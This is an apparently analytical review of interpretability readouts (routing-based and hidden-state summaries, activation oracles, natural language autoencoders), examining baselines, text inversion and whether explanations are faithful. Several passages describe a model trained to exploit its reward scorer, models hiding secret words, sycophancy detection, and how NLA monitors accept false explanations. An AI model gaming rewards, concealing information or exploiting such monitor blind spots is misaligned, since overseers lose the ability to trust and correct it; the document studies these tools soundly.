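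R64 estimates the same 64 readings from routing. The models are mixture-of-experts networks. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, the router picks four of 32 and gives each a weight. Chen and colleagues averaged each expert's weight over the run at three layers and added one entropy per layer, which makes $3 \times 32 + 3 = 99$ numbers. A ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) then predicts J64 from them. On held-out questions, the median correlation between an axis and its estimate was 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the model and effort setting. R64 also takes less computation, because the software that runs the model already records the routing, while J64 requires feeding the finished text through the model a second time.

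### Principal components in place of named axes

If J64 predicts well because its axes track concepts the model is reasoning with, other summaries of the same size should do worse. Chen and colleagues tested this with PC64, the first 64 principal components of the same hidden states. They call this a capacity control. It holds capacity fixed by giving the classifier 64 inputs either way, so only the directions change.

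The classifier had to pick the run most likely to be correct out of 64 runs on the same question. Chen and colleagues trained it on one set of 30 questions and tested it on three other sets. The table shows the percentage of correct picks and the difference between the two readouts, in percentage points.

| Effort | Random pick | J64 | J64 minus PC64 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35.1 | 41.9 | −3.3 | −7.8 to +1.1 |
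| Medium | 66.5 | 68.1 | −2.2 | −6.7 to +2.5 |
| High | 70.9 | 77.5 | −1.7 | −4.0 to +0.3 |

PC64 did slightly better at every setting, but all three intervals include zero. They are too wide to show that the readouts are equally good. At low effort, PC64 could be ahead by 7.8 points, more than J64's whole gain over a random pick. But the intervals limit J64's advantage to at most 2.5 points. The prediction therefore does not depend on the vocabulary-based axes, and a standard compression of the hidden states does about as well.

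Chen and colleagues write that the two readouts span nearly the same subspace, based on a canonical correlation analysis, which pairs combinations of J64 axes with the combinations of PC64 components that match them best. The top five pairs correlate at 0.986 to 0.999, but only 19 to 23 of the 64 pairs exceed 0.9, so only about a third of the directions overlap closely. That third may contain most of the information that matters for picking runs, since the two classifiers' scores correlate at 0.74 to 0.88.

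Joining the readouts raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points over J64 alone, but every interval again included zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the second set of directions carries no additional information, but the intervals are too wide to establish this. Still, the results show no sign that the two readouts complement each other. At low effort, the joined readout did worse than PC64 alone, which led J64 by 3.3 points, more than the largest gain from joining.

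J64's advantage is that its axes are easier to name. In an audit, 51 of its 64 axes were highly readable, compared with 32 of the principal components. Some of this difference is built in, because J64's axes are averages of vocabulary directions and so lie close to words. Readability also doesn't show that a name is right. For 16 axes, the reading rose sharply when related words appeared in the text. Another 19 have a coherent set of related words that the model hardly ever writes, 26 seem to mark the kind of text (digits or non-English script, for example), and three had to be renamed. Two axes named after the word "intersection" have opposite relations to correctness.

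The best evidence for any of the names comes from an intervention. Chen and colleagues boosted the experts that push the hidden state along three axes associated with splitting a problem into cases. The model began listing case after case, with 100 case headings in one run. An equally strong boost to unrelated experts produced no case headings in 160 runs. Both edits ruined the model's accuracy, but only the targeted one caused the kind of failure expected from the axes' names. Researchers could not have come up with this experiment from unnamed principal components.

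### Token counts as the text baseline

For the aperture control, Chen and colleagues replaced the hidden states with the text. They counted how often each of the 3,000 most common tokens appeared in a run, took logarithms and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. The text classifier therefore had 47 times as many inputs as the J64 classifier. The AUC compares correct and incorrect runs on the same problem, so a classifier can't raise its score by recognising hard problems.

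| Effort | Text | Text and J64 | Gain from J64 | Gain from R64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.584 | 0.718 | 0.135 | 0.128 |
| Medium | 0.586 | 0.715 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| High | 0.730 | 0.827 | 0.096 | 0.093 |

(The gains are separate estimates, so they can differ from the other columns in the last digit.)

Neither the number of inputs nor the difficulty of the problems can explain these gains. Token frequencies can't either, at least to the extent that a linear classifier can use them.

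The high-effort gain is the least secure. Unfinished runs counted as failures, and 41% of high-effort runs reached the token limit. Of the runs that finished, 96.2% were correct, so about 95% of failures were unfinished runs. J64 may therefore be detecting runs that go on too long rather than mistakes. When Chen and colleagues labelled the runs by a convention based on finished answers, the interval for the high-effort gain included zero, while the gains at low and medium effort remained positive.

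Chen and colleagues describe the two summaries as matched because both reduce a run to a single vector without using token order, but the hidden states averaged in J64 already depend on that order. If one run contains "12, wait, 14" and an otherwise identical run contains "14, wait, 12", their token counts are the same. Their average hidden states can still differ, because attention has mixed earlier tokens into each hidden state. J64 therefore has access to order through a language model with 20 billion parameters, while the text classifier has no access to order.

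The J64 readings also contain no information that the prompt and the text lack, despite the title *Beyond the Trace*. This follows from the data processing inequality, because Chen and colleagues obtained the readings by feeding the finished text back through the model. In the paper's opening example, two runs on one problem share a span of 15 tokens but have different J64 readings over it. The readings differ because the hidden states depend on the text before the span, which was different in each run.

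The paper also argues that J64 doesn't just echo words, because at 99.6% of the positions where an axis reads high, none of the axis's 20 related words appears within eight tokens. But these words occur at most 0.7 times per thousand tokens. A 17-token window around a random position would contain one at most about 1.2% of the time, so the figure would be at least 98.8% by chance. An axis can also follow words outside its list. One axis whose related words are mostly non-English rises and falls with a group of experts that is most active on "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

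### Stronger readers of the same text

Other experiments show that a word-count baseline can miss much of the information in a text. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), classifiers used the history of an agent's session to predict whether a file was locked. A classifier on weighted word counts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and a probe on hidden states reached 0.79. A simple program that replayed the history in order was right every time, so the text contained the complete answer.

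In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) predicted whether a model was planning, deriving, checking or doing one of three other things in each segment of its reasoning. Features from the router reached an F1 of 0.709, averaged over the six labels, compared with 0.566 for weighted word counts. The labels came from another language model, GPT-5.5, which was given only the text, so the gap of 0.143 can't reflect anything missing from the text.

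The cases above undermine the inference made in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which subtracts the AUROC of a word-count classifier from that of a hidden-state probe and takes any positive difference (0.197 in its test) to indicate information absent from the text.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried a stronger text reader. He used the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning to predict whether it would solve logic questions, including only runs that had not yet stated an answer. A hidden-state probe reached an AUROC of 0.758 and weighted word counts reached 0.641. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, closed the gap with the probe by reaching 0.770. But a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 0.552, and DeBERTa fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each run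 by its first answer instead of its last. A strong text reader's success shows that the signal is in the text, but its failure is inconclusive because the reader may have trained badly.

A text baseline can work well without a large model. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, chose eleven features of mathematical reasoning, such as the position of the final answer and how often the model backtracked. A classifier on these features reached an AUROC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Hidden-state probes reached 0.81 for both. The gap was above zero but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance. They compared runs across problems, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those for J64.

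How researchers build the baseline can reverse a conclusion. In *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) measured how much image features improve predictions of brain activity that already use a written description of the image. In brain areas that respond to places, the image features added more to a short caption than to a long narrative, by 0.012 and 0.015 in the two people studied. When the researchers used four captions instead of one to match the narrative's length, and kept the images, brain data and image features the same, the differences became −0.031 and −0.023.

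Chen and colleagues leave text baselines that use word order to future work. Fine-tuning a reader on runs of up to 32,768 tokens would take a lot of compute, but a test similar to Ashuach and colleagues' comparison between models would take less. Chen and colleagues could feed gpt-oss-20b's finished runs to a different language model, compress that model's hidden states to 64 numbers and average them over each run. This readout would have the same capacity as J64 and the same access to word order. If it improved on the token counts as much as J64 does, J64's gain would come from reading the text well. If J64 improved on them clearly more, gpt-oss-20b's own activations would make some information easier to read than another model's do.

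### Routing exchanged between runs

R64 could match J64 merely because both reflect the question or the words in the run. To test this, Chen and colleagues removed from J64 whatever they could predict from the run's length and a compressed version of its token counts. Routing still explained 8.2% of the remaining variance ($R^2$) at low effort and 8.5% at medium. When they replaced each run's routing record with that of a sibling, another run on the same question, these figures fell to 1.5% and 1.1%.

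Exchanging routing between sibling runs preserves all its information about the question and breaks its link to the particular run. At least four fifths of the extra explained variance must therefore be specific to the run. But sibling runs differ in their text, and removing token counts doesn't remove word order, so the exchange can't distinguish a hidden process from a detailed record of what the model wrote. Routing is certainly such a record to some extent, because *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) recovered most of the words in short passages from gpt-oss-20b's expert selections alone.

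Chen and colleagues used the same exchange to test a practical application. A classifier scored each run every 256 tokens, and a controller stopped runs that seemed likely to fail and started new ones. At high effort, with up to twice the compute of a single run, the controller delivered a correct answer 63.5% of the time with J64 and 60.8% with R64. When J64-based scores were exchanged between siblings, the rate fell to 57.6%, barely more than the 56.8% of a single uninterrupted run. Restarting therefore adds almost nothing unless the scores identify which run is likely to fail. Since nearly all high-effort failures are unfinished runs, the controller may mostly be learning to stop runs that won't end. Chen and colleagues compared it with the model's token confidence, which reached 59.4%, but not with a classifier that reads the text.

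Classifying directly from the 99 routing numbers (387 in the larger models), without first estimating J64, did no better on average than using R64. Over eight settings, the direct classifier picked correct runs 0.1 points less often on average, and the only difference clearly distinguishable from zero favoured R64 by 3.9 points. R64 is a linear function of the routing numbers, so the direct classifier's best attainable score is at least as high. Estimating J64 first probably helps because the ridge regression learns from 64 detailed targets before the classifier learns from right and wrong answers.

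R64 also kept 95% to 100% of J64's gain over text in gpt-oss-20b, although its estimates of the individual axes were only moderately accurate. At high effort, the median correlation was 0.69, so R64 captured about half the variance of a typical axis. It could still keep most of the gain because the signal for correctness is concentrated in a few axes. Chen and colleagues found that eight axes kept 85% to 95% of J64's gain in AUC, though picking runs with only those eight gave results 9 points worse.

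*Routes of Reasoning* independently supports using routing as a substitute for hidden states, and its comparison controls for the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues predicted the kind of reasoning at single tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B. One layer's 128 router scores gave an F1 of 0.608, against 0.658 for the 2,048 numbers of a hidden state. Router scores from nine layers (1,152 numbers) reached 0.659. Hidden states from the same nine layers, compressed to 1,152 numbers, reached 0.657, so router scores don't need more layers or more inputs than hidden states to match them.

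### The missing gain in the larger model

On gpt-oss-120b, adding J64 to the token counts changed almost nothing, even though J64 alone scored far higher than the text.

| Effort | Text | J64 alone | Gain from adding J64 to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.585 | 0.794 | +0.004 |
| Medium | 0.613 | 0.761 | +0.001 |
| High | 0.722 | 0.865 | −0.001 |

The classifier given both J64 and the text scored about 0.589 at low effort, although it could have scored 0.794 by using J64 alone. The fitting must be at fault. J64 is not redundant, because if the text already contained everything the classifier could get from J64, the text alone would have scored at least as well as J64, and it did not.

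Chen and colleagues suggest that the 3,000 text features dominate the fit. This is plausible because the penalty on large weights is weaker for a signal that several inputs share, as with the repeated inputs in *TriLens*. Many correlated token counts can therefore gain influence with little penalty, while a single J64 axis gets the full penalty. Kirin found a similar imbalance in the opposite direction. When he compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few surface features, the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight in one dataset, and the combined probe scored the same as one using the hidden states alone.

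The explanation is incomplete, though, because the smaller model had the same 3,000 text features and 64 axes, and there J64 added 0.096 to 0.135. Something else must differ between the two fits. One way to find out is to give each group of features its own penalty, a method called banded ridge regression:

$$\min_{w_T,\,w_J}\ \lVert y - X_T w_T - X_J w_J\rVert^2 + \lambda_T \lVert w_T\rVert^2 + \lambda_J \lVert w_J\rVert^2.$$

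Here $T$ stands for the text and $J$ for J64. A logistic regression can use the same two penalties. As Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, a large penalty on one group of features effectively removes it from the model. With $\lambda_T$ large enough, the joint model effectively uses J64 alone, so choosing the penalties on validation data should bring its score to about 0.79 or higher. Another option is to train the text and J64 classifiers separately and combine their scores. *Deep Regression Ensembles* (2022) proves that this can beat a single large ridge regression when there are many features relative to the number of examples and the groups are only weakly related.

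If either method raised the joint score above J64's own, the text and J64 would complement each other, and the original fit would have hidden this. A joint score equal to J64's would mean that token counts add nothing to J64. If the score stayed near 0.59, the researchers should check whether they had matched each run's J64 readings to the right text, since adding 64 columns of noise would also produce almost no gain.

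Even a repaired fit might show a smaller advantage for J64 than the table suggests. In a stricter test that removes differences between questions, J64's scores on gpt-oss-120b were only 0.665, 0.672 and 0.704, so part of its lead may come from tracking which questions are hard. Picking the best of 64 runs on the same question also removes that advantage. Averaged over the three effort settings, picking by J64 gave a correct run 73.3% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, and picking by token count 72.1%. On gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 62.5% and 58.2%. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, token counts did better than J64, by 87.2% to 85.3%.

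## Language models trained to describe activations

The readouts discussed so far return a number or a label, so a researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. Some newer readouts are language models that take another model's hidden states as input and write about them in English, sometimes on subjects their training didn't cover. Both controls are harder to apply to these readouts, because a language model already contains a lot of knowledge and can often infer which text an activation came from.

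### What goes in and what comes out

Pan and colleagues introduced the basic method, LatentQA, in 2024. Their data are conversations that open with an instruction for how the assistant should behave, for example like a pirate. They recorded a model's activations from parts of each conversation. They then trained a language model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", with the correct answers drawn from the instruction.

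Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no classification questions and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt names a layer, contains one placeholder token per activation, and ends with a question. After the oracle's second layer, each placeholder's hidden state $h_i$ receives an activation $v_i$ from the model under study:

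$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

The remaining layers run as usual, and the oracle generates its answer. The formula rescales every activation to the length of the placeholder's own hidden state, so the oracle receives the direction of $v_i$ but not its length. The aperture therefore excludes anything the network stores only in the length.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without being asked questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives a fixed prompt in which a single activation replaces one token, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, receives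 only the explanation and predicts the original activation $h$. Training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close to $h$ and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer. The paper measures success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the $R^2$ of the predictions. The NLAs for Anthropic's Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Both models are first trained on Claude-written summaries of the source texts, because some early runs without this step drifted into garbled text even as their FVE rose.

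### Knowledge that the readout brings with it

A linear probe on one hidden state of Qwen3-8B has 4,097 parameters, and an oracle for the same model has about 8 billion. The usual capacity control would replace the oracle with a smaller readout, but a different language model can't simply be substituted. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked LatentQA-trained models for facts such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 60% of the questions correctly from its own activations. Ministral 8B, which is the same size, answered about 8% correctly from Llama's activations, even after training on them.

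Random labels don't solve the problem either, because they measure what a probe can memorise during its training, and most of an oracle's knowledge predates that training. A more direct test is to ask the oracle the question without giving it an activation, which leaves its capacity unchanged and closes its aperture completely. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports this test on topics that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The oracle for Qwen3 sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently loosened the model's censorship, so its answers came from its own weights. The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this test as a standard check.

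Li and colleagues tested a readout on activations that could not contain the answer. They trained a LatentQA model on facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a Llama model that had not been trained on those facts. Averaged over six questions, the LatentQA model named the right attribute 27% of the time, compared with 24% when the Llama model had also been trained on the facts. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so guessing accounts for some of this accuracy, but training the Llama model on the facts made no visible difference.

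The same doubt applies to a striking NLA result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers. Its training data included documents about a made-up Oxford study of such errors, and NLA explanations sometimes named the study. But the researchers note that the verbalizer began as a copy of this model, so its weights already held implicit knowledge of the documents. Running that verbalizer on activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents, would show how often it names the study without getting it from the activations.

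### Text inversion

An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then answer as anyone reading that text would. Researchers call this text inversion. Text inversion is a serious possibility for activation oracles because about 600,000 of their million training examples train them to predict neighbouring words.

Li and colleagues tested it by giving the question and the original text to an ordinary copy of the same model. They also tried Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy with no special training. The table shows average accuracy in percent across six kinds of facts.

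| Readout | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One token's activation | 38 | 27 |
| LatentQA-trained | All activations at one layer | 64 | 61 |
| Ordinary copy | Text only | 64 | 68 |

The ordinary copy is a text-only baseline of roughly equal strength, and it matches or beats both methods, so these questions can't show that activations reveal anything about the model beyond its input. But they also don't show that the LatentQA model was reconstructing the input text, so Li and colleagues checked whether that was feasible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the result to an ordinary Llama. It answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% for the LatentQA model reading the same layer.

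Restricting the input to a single position makes inversion harder but doesn't prevent it. Text rebuilt from one token's activation still yielded 31% correct answers, while Patchscopes got 10% from one activation at the same layer. Karvonen and colleagues used one position per text when they tested their oracles on seven new classification tasks. The oracles did well, but even a partial reconstruction of a text would reveal its topic and language. A narrow aperture can also help an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single token worked better than the whole sequence for recovering a secret word.

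Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not use a text-only reader as a baseline for their NLA evaluations. They expected a language model given the full input to score highly on all of them, and used the evaluations only to compare NLAs with one another.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did make the comparison, on questions that a small model answers badly from text. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen did better with NLA explanations of four to eight activations than with the document. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen when both had only the document, so the text contained the answers and the NLA made more of that information usable for Qwen. The baseline is slightly unfair, because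 the verbalizer is a Qwen model with extra training and the Qwen model that read the document had none. A Qwen model trained to name these attributes from text might close the gap.

Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based methods did no better than a reader of the transcript on one practical task, predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

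### Questions that the text does not settle

The data processing inequality limits hidden states to the information in the text only if the network's weights are fixed and known. Suppose that researchers train several versions of a model, each with its own secret $Y$. The hidden state now depends on the weights $W$ as well as the text $X$, and the inequality becomes

$$I(Y; h(X,W)) \le I(Y; X, W).$$

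If the text contains no information about the secret, $I(Y;X)$ is zero and even an unlimited text reader can only guess. The hidden state may still contain information about the secret, so above-chance accuracy on such a question can't come from text inversion.

Karvonen and colleagues ran such tests on 20 Gemma models that other researchers had trained for the game Taboo, in which the model gives clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method based on model internals. They also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, with attributes assigned at random, and gave each model a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for the open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time. Often only three to five people shared an attribute, so guessing would succeed about 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles had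 never seen activations from these altered models, so they can't have memorised the answers.

Li and colleagues, who devised the test with invented people, got worse results from LatentQA-trained models. Accuracy was between 0 and 8% on randomly assigned real attributes, and zero when the attributes were made-up words. The zero is weak evidence about the activations, and the test with real attributes is fairer, because a language model is unlikely to produce a word it has never seen in training, even if the activation encodes it. Similarly, Nadaf's MLP could hardly output an answer that was missing from its training data.

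A different approach keeps the visible tokens identical and changes the text before them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes 54 short passages, such as "No, because it's a", that Qwen3-32B had written both for complete problems and for problems with key information missing. The oracle received activations only from the passage. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

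This suggests that the oracle relied on the words, but a yes-or-no verdict is a coarse measure. Other researchers later tested whether an oracle could tell when a model was yielding to a user's opinion. Its stated answers were right only half the time, but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Comparing the "yes" and "no" scores across the 54 pairs would show whether the activations had an effect that did not appear in the verdicts.

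The same oracles did pass one test that inversion can't explain. When the experimenters weakly steered the model towards talking like a pirate, its text stayed almost the same. The oracle detected the change, but a reader given only the text did not.

### Decoding inside the oracle

When an oracle fails to name a secret, the model's activations may lack it, or the oracle may receive it and not report it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a case where the second explanation fits better. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained a new oracle on each version's activations. The table shows how often the oracles recovered the word from models trained only on the game and willing to give hints.

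| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word (%) | Word or close associate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94 | 99 |
| A model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| A model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

In the top row, the standard oracle reads the word from the activations, so they must contain it, and the failure in the bottom row must arise inside the specialised oracle. To locate the failure, Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' hidden states while they answered. When the Taboo models were giving hints, a probe near the end of the oracle identified the secret word about 93% of the time in every specialised oracle, almost as often as in the standard one (94.3%), where chance was 20%. But when the logit lens was applied to the same layer, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788 among possible next tokens in the leaf oracle, compared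 with 3 in the standard oracle. This suggests that the word was present in the specialised oracle's hidden states but the last steps did not turn it into an answer.

The probe result is less secure than it looks because the probe read an average over the tokens of the oracle's answer. If the leaf oracle tends to write "tree" when it reads a leaf model, a probe can learn to associate "tree" with leaf. According to the paper's appendix, the activations entered the oracle at layer 18. If so, the hidden states at layer 4 could reflect them only through words the oracle had already written, yet probes at layer 4 scored about 98%. The probe may also have recognised individual Taboo models rather than their words, since there were only ten models and the paper doesn't state that each model's examples were kept entirely in either the training set or the test set. Probing the last token before the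 answer and testing on models left out of the probe's training would address both problems.

An intervention gives better evidence that the secret word's signal reached layers 18 to 23 of the oracle. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's extra trained weights from those layers only, the probability of the secret word rose again. Removing the weights could have this effect only if the signal had reached those layers.

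The likely cause is that the secret word left a trace in all the activations the oracle trained on but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle could ignore that trace without increasing its training loss. An oracle's failure to report a property is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it, particularly if the property was constant throughout the oracle's training.

### The explanation as a narrow channel

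NLA training also discards text that is the same for every activation. Researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the verbalizer's first stage of training. After that stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence. It disappeared completely within 100 steps of training for reconstruction, or 12% of the total. Because it never varied, the sentence gave the reconstructor no information, and it took up space in explanations limited to 150 tokens.

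The explanation is the reconstructor's entire aperture, so its length limits how much information the reconstructor can receive. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,600 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. Readable English carries far less than the maximum, so an NLA must leave out most of the detail.

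A length penalty narrows this channel further. An experimenter trained several NLAs for Qwen3-8B, reducing their reward by a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each token they wrote.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Change in length | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −28% | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | about −40% | −0.015 |

More than a quarter of the usual text was unnecessary for reconstruction. Some of the reduction comes from terser wording and some probably from dropped claims, but the experimenter could not say how much came from each. A claim in an ordinary NLA explanation may therefore be there only because there was no pressure to remove it.

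Under the strongest penalty (0.03), explanations shrank to a few words that usually repeated the end of the input text. Apparently, the short description that best reconstructs an activation is a quotation. Another NLA, initially trained to quote the last 64 tokens of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67, the same as a standard NLA trained for comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their NLAs can't invert the whole input, because the input texts are longer than the explanations. But the NLAs could still invert the most recent part, and they sometimes quote the text word for word.

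### Accurate reconstruction from false statements

The researchers who added the Carthage sentence also trained an NLA on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, although a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims about the text as true. In the normal version, training for reconstruction lowered the share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

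False words can still help reconstruction because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together. If the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every activation about cats, the reconstructor would learn to produce a cat activation from "dog", and the FVE would not fall. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler, real example. The source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and one of the names in the explanation was "Tracy Ellzell", which is wrong but ends with part of the right name.

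Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a judge model that saw only an explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or the training.

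Reconstruction can also fail to reward a claim that is true and informative. Lek and colleagues show that, for activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest expected squared error after reading an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\rVert.$$

Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, as all four directions do. The error therefore stays at 2, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for providing this information.

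A high FVE shows that the explanation distinguishes one activation from others, but not that the explanation is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested both. An activation's true account had a better reconstruction score than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent accounts that falsified one, two or four claims about the same activation only 56% to 64% of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the score depends on where the words move the reconstructed vector, regardless of what they assert.

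Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely. This check doesn't test whether the explanations are true, because a false claim stays false when paraphrased. The team also deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to verify any single claim.

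These checks concern statements about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. Researchers mostly want NLAs for statements about what the model is computing, and testing those requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so in this case the words did correspond to something the model used.
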